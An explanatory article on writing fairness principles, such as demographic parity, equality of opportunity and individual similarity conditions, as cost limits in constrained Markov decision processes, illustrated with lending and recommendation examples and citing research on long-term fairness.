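# Writing fairness principles as cost limits in reinforcement learning

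## What is a fairness constraint on a reinforcement-learning policy?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow its actions. Such a system could help decide who gets a loan, a health subsidy or bail. If it pursues only reward, it may serve one group of people much worse than another. A fairness constraint is a limit that the designer sets on some measure of this unfairness. The system then looks for the decision rule that earns the most reward within that limit.

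Most research on fairness in machine learning developed around one-shot classification, a simpler problem in which a program sorts each person once, without considering the consequences. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, date the study of fairness in reinforcement learning only to 2017 and describe it as still young.

### A lender as a Markov decision process

*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) models a lender who meets the same applicants round after round. The lender does not know an applicant's true chance of repaying and estimates it as α/(α+β), where α and β are running tallies of good and bad signs. The *state* is what the model records about the applicant at a given moment, namely the applicant's group, α and β. The lender has two *actions*, offering a loan or denying one. After each action the applicant moves to a new state, which is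 called a *transition*. Repayment adds 1 to α and default adds 1 to β. A refusal may also add something to β, because an applicant without a loan may turn to more expensive credit and end up poorer.

For example, an applicant with tallies of 4 and 1 starts with an estimate of 80%. A repaid loan raises it to 83% and a default lowers it to 67%. If a refusal adds 0.5 to the second tally, it lowers the estimate to 73%.

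A model of this kind is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The lender's policy might be to always offer a loan when the estimate is above 80%, offer one half the time when it is exactly 80%, and never offer one when it is lower.

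To compare policies the lender needs a single figure for each. That figure is the *return*, the expected sum of rewards over time:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arriving in state $s_{t+1}$. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a profit of 100 counts as 90 if it comes one round later and 81 if two rounds later.

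### Adding the limits

A *constrained MDP* has everything an MDP has, plus one or more *cost functions*. Each cost function $C_i$ attaches a number to every transition, just as the reward does, and its expected discounted sum is $J_{C,i}(\pi)$. Each also has a *threshold* $d_i$. The task becomes:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C,i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Engineers widely use cost limits for safety, where a cost might count a robot's collisions. *SCALES* (Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh, 2022) translates fairness principles into this common format. Cost limits can also express minimum guarantees, since setting a minimum for a benefit is the same as setting an upper limit on its negative.

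Fairness is somewhat harder to write as a cost limit than safety is. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, point out that most fairness definitions can be written as constraints, but that work on constrained MDPs has mainly limited a cost that depends on the state. A collision is bad in itself, whereas a refused loan may be unfair only in comparison with what happened to somebody else. A fairness limit therefore usually has to compare two totals.

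An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state. But Wen and colleagues prove that under a fairness constraint, the best policy may have to randomise. They also show that in some MDPs, no policy can achieve exact equality between groups.

### The occupancy measure

Constrained MDPs are easier to reason about in terms of where a policy spends its time. The *occupancy measure* gives, for each pair of a state and an action, the discounted share of time that the policy spends there. Wen and colleagues define it in this way, and one of their methods for finding fair policies, which works with these shares directly, builds on Altman's work of 1999. In symbols:

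$$\Lambda_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The factor (1−γ) makes the shares add up to 1. The return is then a weighted sum of the shares:

$$J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \Lambda_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward averaged over possible next states. This follows from reordering a sum. The expected reward in any one round is the probability of each state-action pair times the reward for that pair. Add up the discounted rounds, collect the terms that belong to the same pair, and each reward ends up multiplied by the pair's total weight. The rewards are fixed numbers, so the return is linear in the occupancy measure. The same steps work for any cost, provided that the cost of a pair is also a fixed number that stays the same when the policy changes.

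Suppose a lender spends 60% of discounted time lending to applicants with good scores, 10% lending to applicants with poor scores and 30% refusing applicants with poor scores. A loan of the first kind earns 100 on average, one of the second kind loses 50, and a refusal earns nothing. The average reward per round is 0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 55, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 55 / (1 − 0.9) = 550. If a cost function assigns 1 to every refusal, the expected cost is 0.3 per round, or a discounted total of 3, so the policy exceeds a threshold of 2.

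Neither quantity is linear in the policy. Changing the probability of a loan in one state also changes how often applicants reach every later state, and the probabilities multiply. That is the reason for working with occupancy. The time spent in each state has to match the applicants who start there plus those who arrive from other states, which limits the shares the lender can choose, but this condition is also linear. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recovers a policy from the shares by dividing the share of each state-action pair by the total share of its state. States with a share of zero are unreachable, so the policy can take any action there.

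Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026), a team at the ride-hailing company Lyft, apply this form to company records in *Next Best Action*. They sort riders into eight states by how recently, how often and how profitably they ride, and decide each week whether to send a coupon. Their cap on coupon spending is a linear limit on the occupancy measure. So is their fairness guardrail, which sets a minimum share of decisions that send a given offer to a given customer segment, so that the system does not neglect any segment altogether. They estimate a 19% gain in long-run customer value over the company's past practice. That estimate is for a policy under the coupon cap and uses historical data rather than a live trial, so it gives little evidence of what the fairness guardrail would do.

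### Whose reward?

So far "reward" has meant what the lender gets, but a fairness constraint normally concerns what the applicant gets. Wen and colleagues define a reward for each. The lender's reward is expected profit minus a penalty for risk. The *individual's reward* is 1 if the applicant gets a loan offer and 0 otherwise. The lender maximises its own reward while keeping the *disparity* within a tolerance ε. The disparity is the difference between the average individual's reward in the majority and in the minority.

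With this definition of the individual's reward, a fair policy always exists, because the lender can ignore the state and offer everyone a loan with the same probability. Both groups then get the same average reward, though the policy may be very bad for profit.

Balakrishnan and colleagues make the same separation for any number of people. Each person has their own reward, and an additional shared reward can represent the decision-maker's interests, such as the cost of a subsidy.

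The individual's reward is an important modelling choice. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) also gives lender and applicant separate reward functions, but in its example the applicant scores 1 when the decision matches their ability to repay. A loan to someone who will default therefore scores 0 and a refusal scores 1, whereas the definition of Wen and colleagues counts that loan as a benefit. With the same set of loans, a lender could close the gap between groups under one definition and open it under the other.

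The second choice is what to require of these rewards or of the decisions behind them. Most criteria in the literature fall into three families.

- **Group** criteria require average outcomes to be equal, or nearly so, across groups that differ in a *sensitive attribute* such as race or gender.
- **Individual** criteria require a decision-maker to treat comparable people alike.
- **Causal** criteria limit how far a sensitive attribute may influence a decision or its result, sometimes only along particular causal routes.

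### Why one-shot fairness is not enough

A group criterion that is a good rule for one round of loans may not be enough when applied in every round. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) did the most to raise this concern. In its model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so a loan does not always benefit the person who gets it.

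Liu and colleagues compared how three profit-maximising lenders affect the average score of a disadvantaged group. The first has no fairness constraint. The second must lend to both groups at the same rate, a criterion known as demographic parity. The third must lend at the same rate to those in each group who would repay, which is known as equality of opportunity. The researchers proved that either criterion can raise the group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The unconstrained lender never lowers it, assuming that any loan with a positive expected profit also has a positive expected effect on the borrower's score.

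They then ran the model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, with Black and white borrowers as the two groups. A repaid loan added 75 points and a default took away 150, so a loan raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two in three. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender needs a higher chance of repayment, 80%, to break even.

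This leaves a band of applicants, between 67% and 80%, whom a profit-maximising lender turns away although a loan would probably do them good. Jabbari and Wang call them "investment candidates". A fairness rule helps the group if it lowers the lender's cut-off into this band, but lowering it well below the band produces loans that cost the lender money and damage the borrowers' scores. In the simulation, demographic parity lowered the cut-off that far, and the average score of Black borrowers fell. Equality of opportunity had roughly the same effect on their scores as profit maximisation. When Liu and colleagues set the loss from a default at ten times the profit from a repaid loan, the lender became more cautious with everyone, and demographic parity no longer lowered Black borrowers' average score.

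The 2018 model covers a single round of loans and one change of score, though later papers often cite it as a result about fairness rules applied repeatedly. This is enough to show the danger, but not where repeated rounds would lead. The model also assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. Wen and colleagues allow refusals to do harm, and the more harm they do, the stronger the case for lending more freely. The 2018 result is therefore best read as a proof that the effect can be helpful or harmful, depending on facts about borrowers that the fairness criterion leaves out.

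Feedback can also work in favour of fairness. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a similar lending model and measures unfairness by the burden on the worse-off group. Suppose that giving loans to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state less costly to the lender than refusing them would. Then, if the lender gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy does at least as well on both profit and fairness once scores have changed, and strictly better on one of them. This happens because marginal borrowers who repay come back as better customers.

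In all these results, the lender cannot tell what a fairness rule will do by looking only at today's applicants. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) likewise concludes that one-shot approaches fail to capture unfairness over longer periods. Wen and colleagues tested this in simulation with two learning methods that ignore the dynamics of their lending model. The first assumed that decisions leave the applicant population unchanged, and it learned unfair policies. The second guarded against the worst possible change in every round, and its policies were fair but performed poorly. An MDP models how the population changes, so a limit on a long-run cost can take those changes into account.

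### Limits, penalties and objectives

A constraint is only one way for a designer to include fairness. Liu and colleagues set out three versions of the same lending problem that show how these approaches differ.

With a *hard limit*, the lender chooses the most profitable policy among those whose lending rates for the two groups are equal or differ by no more than a set tolerance. The designer chooses how much disparity to allow, and the loss of profit follows from that choice.

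With a *penalty*, the lender maximises profit minus λ times a measure of the gap between the two rates. Every policy is allowed, but a larger gap lowers a policy's score. The designer now chooses how much weight to give the gap relative to profit, and the size of the gap follows from the optimisation. At λ = 0 this is plain profit maximisation, and as λ grows without bound the solution approaches that of the hard limit. Reuel and Ma describe systems with several agents that work this way, in which each agent's reward falls if it takes much more or much less than the average.

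A *change of objective* makes fairness or welfare part of the lender's goal. In Liu and colleagues' version, the lender maximises the improvement in the disadvantaged group's average score, under the constraint that profit stays within a set amount of its maximum. The lender no longer considers the other group's lending rate. Another version replaces the total reward with a social welfare function, which combines everyone's individual rewards into one number. The maximin rule, which Balakrishnan and colleagues include in their framework, counts only the reward of whoever is worst off.

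## How is equality between groups written as a cost limit?

In a single round of loans, demographic parity compares the lending rates of two groups. In an MDP, it has to compare what each group receives over time.

### Equal returns

Wen and colleagues take everyone who starts in group $z$, follow them under a policy π, and average the individual's reward ρ, with later rounds counting for less:

$$V_z(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \rho(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, z_0 = z\right]$$

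*Demographic parity* between groups A and B holds when $V_A = V_B$. A tolerance ε relaxes this to $|V_A - V_B| \le ε$. If ρ counts loan offers, $V_z$ is the discounted share of decisions about group $z$ that end in an offer. With ε = 0.1, a lender may approve 60% of requests from one group and 50% from the other.

*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) extends this to any number of groups by requiring that the returns of every pair of groups, over a fixed number of rounds, differ by at most ε. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2022) calls the requirement *return parity*. It compares discounted totals instead of averages, which multiplies every number by 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, a gap of 0.1 per round is a gap of 1 in returns.

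A lender could satisfy these definitions by refusing one group in early rounds and favouring it later. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) rules this out by requiring parity at every time step.

*Equality of opportunity* makes the same comparison, but only among qualified people. In the loan model of Wen and colleagues, an applicant is qualified if their true chance of repaying is at least some level $p_0$. The limit doesn't restrict how the lender treats unqualified applicants. Satija and colleagues also cover *equalised odds*, which requires parity among the qualified and, separately, among the unqualified.

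In an MDP, people can gain or lose qualifications because of the decisions. The definition sorts applicants by their status at the start, so someone who starts out qualified but becomes a worse risk after several refusals stays in the comparison. In practice, the lender has to sort applicants by its own estimates, and if these are less accurate for one group, it will compare the wrong people.

### The signed cost

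A single cost total can compare two groups if the cost is positive for one group and negative for the other.

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the groups' shares of the people who enter the system. If nobody changes group, then group A always accounts for a share $p_A$ of the occupancy measure $\Lambda_\pi$. Wen and colleagues use this fact to write a group's average as a sum over that group's states, divided by the group's share:

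$$V_A(\pi) = \frac{1}{p_A}\sum_{s \in A,\,a} \Lambda_\pi(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)$$

Subtracting the same expression for group B gives the gap as a single sum over all states and actions:

$$V_A - V_B = \sum_{s,a}\Lambda_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a), \qquad c(s,a) = \rho(s,a)\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(z=A)}{p_A} - \frac{\mathbf{1}(z=B)}{p_B}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(z=A)$ equals 1 if the state belongs to someone in group A and 0 otherwise. The function $c$ assigns a fixed number to each state and action, so it is an ordinary cost function. Its expected value per round is the gap between the groups. Parity is then written as two limits, which require the expected values of $c$ and $-c$ each to be at most ε. The first limits group A's advantage, and the second limits group B's. For discounted totals, the threshold becomes ε/(1−γ).

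Suppose the groups are the same size and the lender approves 60% of requests from A and 30% from B. Each loan to A has a cost of 1/0.5 = 2, each loan to B has a cost of −2, and refusals have a cost of 0. Loans to A make up 30% of all decisions and loans to B make up 15%, so the expected cost is 2 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, which is the gap between the two approval rates. If A instead makes up 80% of applicants, a loan to A has a cost of 1.25 and a loan to B has a cost of −5. The expected cost is 1.25 × 0.48 − 5 × 0.06, which is still 0.3. Dividing by each group's share of applicants gives loans to the smaller group more weight, so the result compares approval rates, not numbers of loans.

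For equality of opportunity, the same formula counts only the people who start out qualified, and each $p$ becomes the share of all entrants who are qualified members of that group.

The formula also works for quantities other than loans. Jabbari and Wang limit the gap between the groups' average credit scores after a round of decisions, so ρ is the expected change in an applicant's score. Suppose group A averages 680 points, group B averages 620, and the gap afterwards may be at most 50. The expected signed cost must then be −10 or lower, so the loans must raise B's average by at least 10 points more than A's.

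### Is a group limit a different kind of constraint?

According to several papers, ordinary cost limits do not capture group fairness. Satija and colleagues give the most detailed argument. They write that each constraint in a constrained MDP concerns the return from one reward signal, and that all constraints share one environment. A group limit instead combines the returns of several populations, which may differ in their starting points, their rewards or how they respond to decisions.

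The signed cost shows that this difference is only one of form, provided that the group is part of the state. One transition function can then describe both populations, because the probability of moving to a new state can depend on the group. One cost function can include both groups' rewards, with opposite signs. This is compatible with the view of Balakrishnan and colleagues, who treat fair reinforcement learning as a specialised constrained MDP in which each fairness principle gives the constraints a particular structure.

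Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, use another method to turn parity into ordinary cost limits. They update one group's policy at a time and hold the other groups' returns at their current values. The updated group's return must then be within ε of a known number, which takes two limits, one with the reward as its cost and one with the negative of the reward. Song and colleagues note that updating the groups in turn may miss the best solution. The signed cost avoids this problem by optimising all the groups together.

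The equivalence holds only if the group is observed, stays fixed, and is part of the state. Satija and colleagues make the same assumptions in their method.

- If a lender does not record race, it cannot calculate the signed cost for race at all.
- If people can move between groups, the average over current members of A differs from the average over those who started there. The designer can repair this by adding each person's starting group to the state.
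- If the state leaves out the group, two applicants with the same state can have different costs, so the cost is no longer a function of state and action.

The derivation also treats the shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ as constants. Satija and colleagues describe a college whose admissions encourage more people from the favoured group to apply. The shares then depend on the policy, so the gap becomes a difference between two fractions with changing denominators, which no fixed cost function can reproduce. A minimum for each group is easier to keep linear. "Group A's average benefit is at least 0.4" means the same as "A's total benefit minus 0.4 times A's total number of decisions is at least zero", and both totals are linear in the occupancy measure.

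### The linear program

When the numbers of states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known, a lender can find the best fair policy exactly. Wen and colleagues set the problem up as a *linear program*, which means maximising a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the occupancy shares Λ(s,a), none of which may be negative, and a number $v$, the average benefit that every group will receive:

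$$\max_{\Lambda \ge 0,\;v}\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\Lambda(s,a)R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \Lambda(s',a) = (1-\gamma)D(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}\Lambda(s,a)P(s'\mid s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'$$

$$\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{p_z}\sum_{s\in z,\,a}\Lambda(s,a)\rho(s,a) = v \quad \text{for every group } z$$

The top line is the lender's return. The middle line requires time in each state to match arrivals, with $D$ for the people who start there and $P$ for the transition probabilities. The bottom line is demographic parity. To allow a tolerance, the designer replaces it with the two limits on the signed cost.

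Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the number of states and actions. Wen and colleagues prove that this program finds the best fair policy whenever a fair policy exists. They assume that both groups respond to decisions in the same way, but the derivation only requires that nobody changes group. Satija and colleagues give a linear program in which each group has its own transition probabilities.

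Nobody changes group, so the middle line never links people in different groups, and without the parity condition the lender could solve a separate problem for each group. The parity condition connects these problems because a loan to group B affects how many loans the lender can make to group A.

The solution can contain a different lending rule for each group, even for applicants with the same credit record. A lender that is allowed to measure race but not to use it in decisions needs another constraint, which requires the probability of a loan to be the same for applicants whose states differ only in group. That probability is a ratio of occupancy shares, so requiring it to be equal across groups makes the problem nonlinear. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* also uses a separate policy for each group, but notes that its technique can produce a common policy if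 necessary.

### When no policy is fair, and when the best one needs a lottery

Wen and colleagues use one small example to show why a fair policy may have to randomise and why there may be no fair policy.

Everyone in the majority receives nothing in the first round and 1 in every round after that, whatever the decision-maker does. With γ = 0.5, their discounted average is 0.5. Members of the minority also receive nothing in the first round, but the decision-maker assigns each of them to one of two paths. One path gives 2 in every later round, for an average of 1, and the other gives nothing. A policy that always picks the same path gives the minority an average of 1 or 0, not 0.5. Tossing a fair coin for each person gives an average of 0.5, so only a policy that randomises satisfies parity.

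If the better path were changed to give no reward either, the minority's average would be 0 under every policy, while the majority's would still be 0.5. No policy could then achieve parity or keep the gap within a tolerance below 0.5.

Chi and colleagues show that an unavoidable gap can be any size. In their example, each group starts in a state it can never leave, and only one of the two states gives a reward. Raising that reward widens the gap without bound. An unavoidable gap can also arise in practice if decisions have little effect on the outcome the designer wants to equalise. A designer can check for this before choosing ε by solving the linear program to minimise the gap. Satija and colleagues instead assume that the decision-maker already has a policy that meets the limit with some margin.

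The amount of randomising is usually small. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of permitted solutions, and at a corner each extra binding constraint allows at most one extra nonzero share. With two groups, some optimal fair policy therefore randomises in at most one state. Jabbari and Wang find a similar pattern for a single round of lending under their limit on average scores. If any policy meets the limit, there is a best fair policy that sets a cut-off score for each group, accepts everyone above it, rejects everyone below it and gives loans to only some of the people exactly on it, even though they have the same score and belong to the same group.

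### Limits on exposure in recommendation

Fairness limits can also apply to things that people make or sell. In *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) consider a system that shows a user lists of $K$ items. Popular items tend to get most of the places, which makes them even more popular. The researchers therefore limit the ratio of places given to popular items, $E_0$, to places given to all other items, $E_1$.

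A ratio is not a sum of costs, but here it takes only a little algebra to turn it into one. The condition $E_0/E_1 \le \alpha$ means that $E_0 \le \alpha E_1$. Every list has $K$ places, so $E_1 = K - E_0$. Substituting this gives

$$E_0 \le \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}K$$

The cost is the number of popular items in the list, and the limit is a fixed share of the places. If popular items are 20% of the catalogue, giving both groups the same exposure per item requires α = 20/80 = 0.25. Popular items can then take at most 20% of the places, or two in a list of ten. This limit requires a fixed list length. If the length varies, the designer can instead use the constraint $E_0 - \alpha E_1 \le 0$, whose signed cost adds 1 for each popular item and subtracts α for each of the others. The designer separately chooses whether the ratio must hold for each list or only for the accumulated totals.

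An item's popularity changes with the recommendations it gets, so items can move between these groups. The cost still makes sense because Ge and colleagues limit the exposure of whichever items are popular at the time, not the items that were popular at the start. Strictly, the state should include the popularity counts, since they determine the cost. The state in their model records only the user's recent history and demographic details, and in their long-term tests they handle changing popularity by continuing to update the policy.

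The method was tested on two sets of film ratings from the MovieLens website, one with 100,000 ratings and one with about a million. The popular group was the 20% of films with the most exposure. The table shows what share of the places in lists of 20 went to popular films.

| Maximum share for popular films | Result, smaller dataset | Result, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no limit) | 86% | 92% |
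| 80% | 66% | 71% |
| 40% | 37% | 61% |

On the larger dataset, the policy trained with the 40% limit gave popular films 61% of the places, so writing a limit into the optimisation problem does not guarantee that the learned policy will meet it. The tighter limits also made recommendations less accurate. On the smaller dataset, the share of users' later choices that appeared in the lists fell from 14.5% with no limit to 3.3% with the 40% limit.

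### Where a gap comes from

The signed cost measures the size of a gap but not its cause. In the earlier example, the lender approved 60% of requests from group A and 30% from group B, which gives a signed cost of 0.3. The lender might be using one rule for everyone, such as lending to all applicants with good scores, and 60% of applicants from A have good scores but only 30% from B do. Or 60% of applicants in each group might have good scores, and the lender approves all of those from A but only half of those from B.

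Chi and colleagues separate these causes. They prove that the gap in returns can be no larger than the sum of three parts:

$$|J_A - J_B| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\max|r_A - r_B|}_{\text{rewards}} + \underbrace{R\,\bar d(\pi_A,\pi_B)}_{\text{policies}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{D}(\mu_A,\mu_B)}_{\text{states visited}}\Big)$$

- The **reward** part is the largest difference between what the two groups get from the same action in the same state. No choice of policy can change it.
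- The **policy** part measures how differently the decision-maker treats the groups in the same state. The symbol $\bar d$ stands for the average difference in action probabilities, and $R$ is an upper bound on the size of a reward.
- The **state-visitation** part, $\mathcal{D}$, is a distance between the shares of time that the groups spend in each state. It reflects different starting points and different responses to decisions.

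For the lender with a single rule, the reward and policy parts are zero and the whole gap comes from the states that people are in. The gap for the lender with two rules comes entirely from the policy, so using one rule for everyone would remove it. A lender with a single rule could meet a parity limit by helping members of B build better scores over time or by accepting lower scores from them. The limit allows either, so the optimisation will lead to whichever is more profitable.

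Chi and colleagues use the result to design a learning method for systems with too many states for a linear program. They assume that the groups' reward functions are about the same, train one policy for both groups, and push the groups' distributions over states closer together. On two recommendation datasets, this reduced the gap in returns while maintaining the policy's performance. However, the formula gives only an upper bound on that gap. Two groups can spend their time in quite different states and still have equal returns, so matching the distributions can be a stricter condition than parity.

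### Many overlapping groups

Everyone belongs to several groups at once, and parity for each attribute separately can hide large disparities. For example, a lender might have four equally large groups of applicants: older women, older men, younger women and younger men. If it approves every older woman and every younger man and rejects everyone else, it approves half of all women, half of all men, half of older applicants and half of younger ones. Parity holds for gender and for age, but older men and younger women never get a loan. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) traces the name for this problem, "fairness gerrymandering", to work on classification from 2018.

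One remedy is to impose limits on the intersections too, but their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 intersections, and 20 produce more than a million. Comparing every pair of 1,024 groups in both directions takes 1,047,552 limits. A designer can avoid most of these by adding one unknown, a common level $v$, and requiring every group's average to be within ε/2 of it. This allows exactly the same policies with 2,048 limits, although the number of limits still doubles with each new yes-or-no attribute.

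The number of limits also grows with the number of outcomes that matter. Song and colleagues require parity on several tasks at once, such as clicks and long-term engagement in a recommender system. Each group's policy then has two limits for every combination of a task and another group. In a simulation, two groups of swimmers with different transition probabilities had two similar tasks that both required swimming in the same direction. The method of Satija and colleagues, with a limit on only one task, left a significant gap between the groups on the other.

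*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) changes both the requirement and the method. Instead of comparing groups, it requires every group's expected reward to reach a minimum α. This takes one limit per group and avoids the objection that a decision-maker can achieve equality by making the better-off group worse off.

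To avoid listing every limit, Eaton and colleagues treat the problem as a repeated game between two programs, a "learner" and a "regulator".

1. The learner finds a policy that maximises total reward, with extra weight on the groups that the regulator has picked out.
2. The regulator looks for a group whose reward is furthest below the minimum and puts extra weight on it. A weight of 25 makes each unit of that group's reward count 26 times in the learner's next problem.
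3. After many rounds, the answer is a random mixture of the policies that the learner has produced.

The learner's step is standard reinforcement learning without constraints. In its own step, the regulator searches for one badly served group, so the program never has to go through all of them. For intersections of yes-or-no attributes, Eaton and colleagues prove that the number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 10 attributes to 20 multiplies the number of groups by about a thousand but only doubles its logarithm. The proof assumes that the regulator can find the worst-served group quickly, and a method for doing that may be hard to build in practice.

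The minimum holds only on average over the mixture of policies, so any single policy may leave some group far below the minimum. Eaton and colleagues offer a correction that counts only shortfalls, so a good result under one policy cannot cancel a bad result under another.

Their minimum also differs from parity because it applies to a group's total reward, without dividing by the group's share. If all groups have the same α, a group with few members needs much more reward per person to reach it. In their experiment, a program moves around a network of points sorted into three groups by number of connections. One group contained a single point, and the fair policy had to spend an unusually large share of its time there. A designer can correct for size by setting a different minimum for each group. The experiment reached its minimum for all three groups within a few rounds, but it is a weak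 test because the groups do not overlap and the method was designed for thousands of overlapping groups.

Better algorithms do not solve the shortage of data. If an intersection contains 0.1% of applicants, a lender with 10,000 applicants has about ten people from it. If the true approval rate is 30%, the observed rate among those ten will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, too much to tell whether the lender meets a tolerance of 10 points. The signed cost is also imprecise, because each loan to such a group has a weight of 1,000.

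Ling and Ziani study a similar shortage in a system that learns what different users like. One of their methods learns about every intersection separately. It eventually serves each one well, but in the worst case the learning time grows exponentially with the number of groups. Their other methods pool data from everyone who shares an attribute. In simulations with ratings of books and board games, pooling could work better when people in an intersection had tastes close to those of the larger groups they belonged to. Learning separately worked better when different intersections within the same group preferred different items, which is also when an average for the whole group hides the most variation.

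## How is the demand to treat similar people alike written as a constraint?

A group limit constrains averages, so a lender can meet it and still treat individuals badly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a decision-maker who deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority. A lender who did this would give the minority its full share of loans, but many of the loans would fail, and the lender could use the failures as an excuse to refuse the minority later. To rule out such practices, Dwork and colleagues require decision-makers to treat similar people similarly.

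### The similarity condition

The condition compares two distances. For people $x$ and $y$, $d(x,y)$ measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision, and $D$ measures how differently the policy treats them:

$$D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi(\cdot\mid y)\big) \le L\, d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair } x, y$$

Here $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ stands for the action probabilities that person $x$ faces. A smaller $L$ makes the rule stricter. This kind of rule is called a *Lipschitz condition*. Dwork and colleagues build $L$ into the distance $d$, while later work often writes it separately.

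One choice for $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the only actions are lending and refusing, this is the difference between the two people's chances of a loan. Suppose $d$ is the difference in credit scores and $L$ is 0.005 per point. Then the chances of two applicants 20 points apart can differ by at most 0.1. The chance of a loan can go from 0 to 1 only over a range of at least 200 points, so the lender can't approve everyone with a score of 700 and refuse everyone with 699.

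Dwork and colleagues also consider a version of $D$ based on ratios, which is stricter about rare outcomes. If one person has a 1% chance of a loan and another has a 0.1% chance, the difference is less than one percentage point, but the first person is ten times as likely to get one.

Both versions guarantee only the chance of each result, so two applicants with identical records have the same chance of a loan but may get different decisions.

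A lender can always satisfy this constraint by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, as with parity in loan offers. For one-shot decisions about a known set of people, Dwork and colleagues use a linear program to find the best permitted policy, with the action probabilities as the unknowns.

### Where the distance comes from

Suppose two applicants have the same income and debts but live in different neighbourhoods. If $d$ counts neighbourhood as a large difference, the lender may approve one and refuse the other. This permits redlining, which is denying loans to whole districts, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. If $d$ ignores neighbourhood, the distance between the applicants is zero and their chances of approval must be identical. The inequality is the same in both cases, so the moral judgement is in choosing which differences $d$ counts and by how much.

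Dwork and colleagues want the distance between two people to reflect how similar they truly are for the task or, failing that, the best approximation society can agree on. They want the distance to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator or civil rights organisation to supply it, not the lender. Credit scores already serve as a rough distance between borrowers. The designer could adjust the distance to place the strongest members of a disadvantaged group close to the strongest members of the majority, on the grounds that existing measures miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop.

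Subtracting one person's recorded features from another's is not enough to measure how similar they are. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, whose recorded features differ greatly but who may have a similar risk of stroke.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build a distance from human judgements. In the method from *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), a fair-minded "arbiter" answers a limited number of questions about who is similar to whom. The method measures distances from a few representative people and extends the results to people the arbiter has not seen. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses a panel of experts' scores for a small sample of pairs. No sample can guarantee the condition for every pair in the population, so the paper provides a weaker guarantee.

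The distance between two states of an MDP can also be calculated with a *bisimulation metric*, which counts them as close if the same action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar states. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) use one to pursue parity between groups in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*. However, a distance based on the lender's rewards measures how alike people are for the lender's purposes, which may not be the similarity that matters morally. Causal definitions instead compare a person with the same person had their race or gender been different.

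### Why the condition fits a cost limit badly

A cost function applies to one state at a time, but the similarity condition compares two states, so it needs a separate limit for every pair. A model with 1,000 states has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and each pair needs two inequalities, one in each direction, even if there are only two actions.

If $d$ is the difference in credit scores, the designer only has to compare neighbouring scores, because the differences permitted between neighbours add up to exactly the difference permitted between scores further apart. This reduces 499,500 pairs to 999. People who differ in several features usually can't be put in a single order where the distances add up like this.

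The condition is also not linear in the occupancy measure, because the chance of a loan is a ratio of occupancy shares. If $\Lambda(x)$ is the total share of time spent in state $x$, the condition for two actions is

$$\left|\frac{\Lambda(x,\text{loan})}{\Lambda(x)} - \frac{\Lambda(y,\text{loan})}{\Lambda(y)}\right| \le L\,d(x,y)$$

The denominators depend on the policy, and multiplying them out leaves products of unknowns, which a linear program can't handle.

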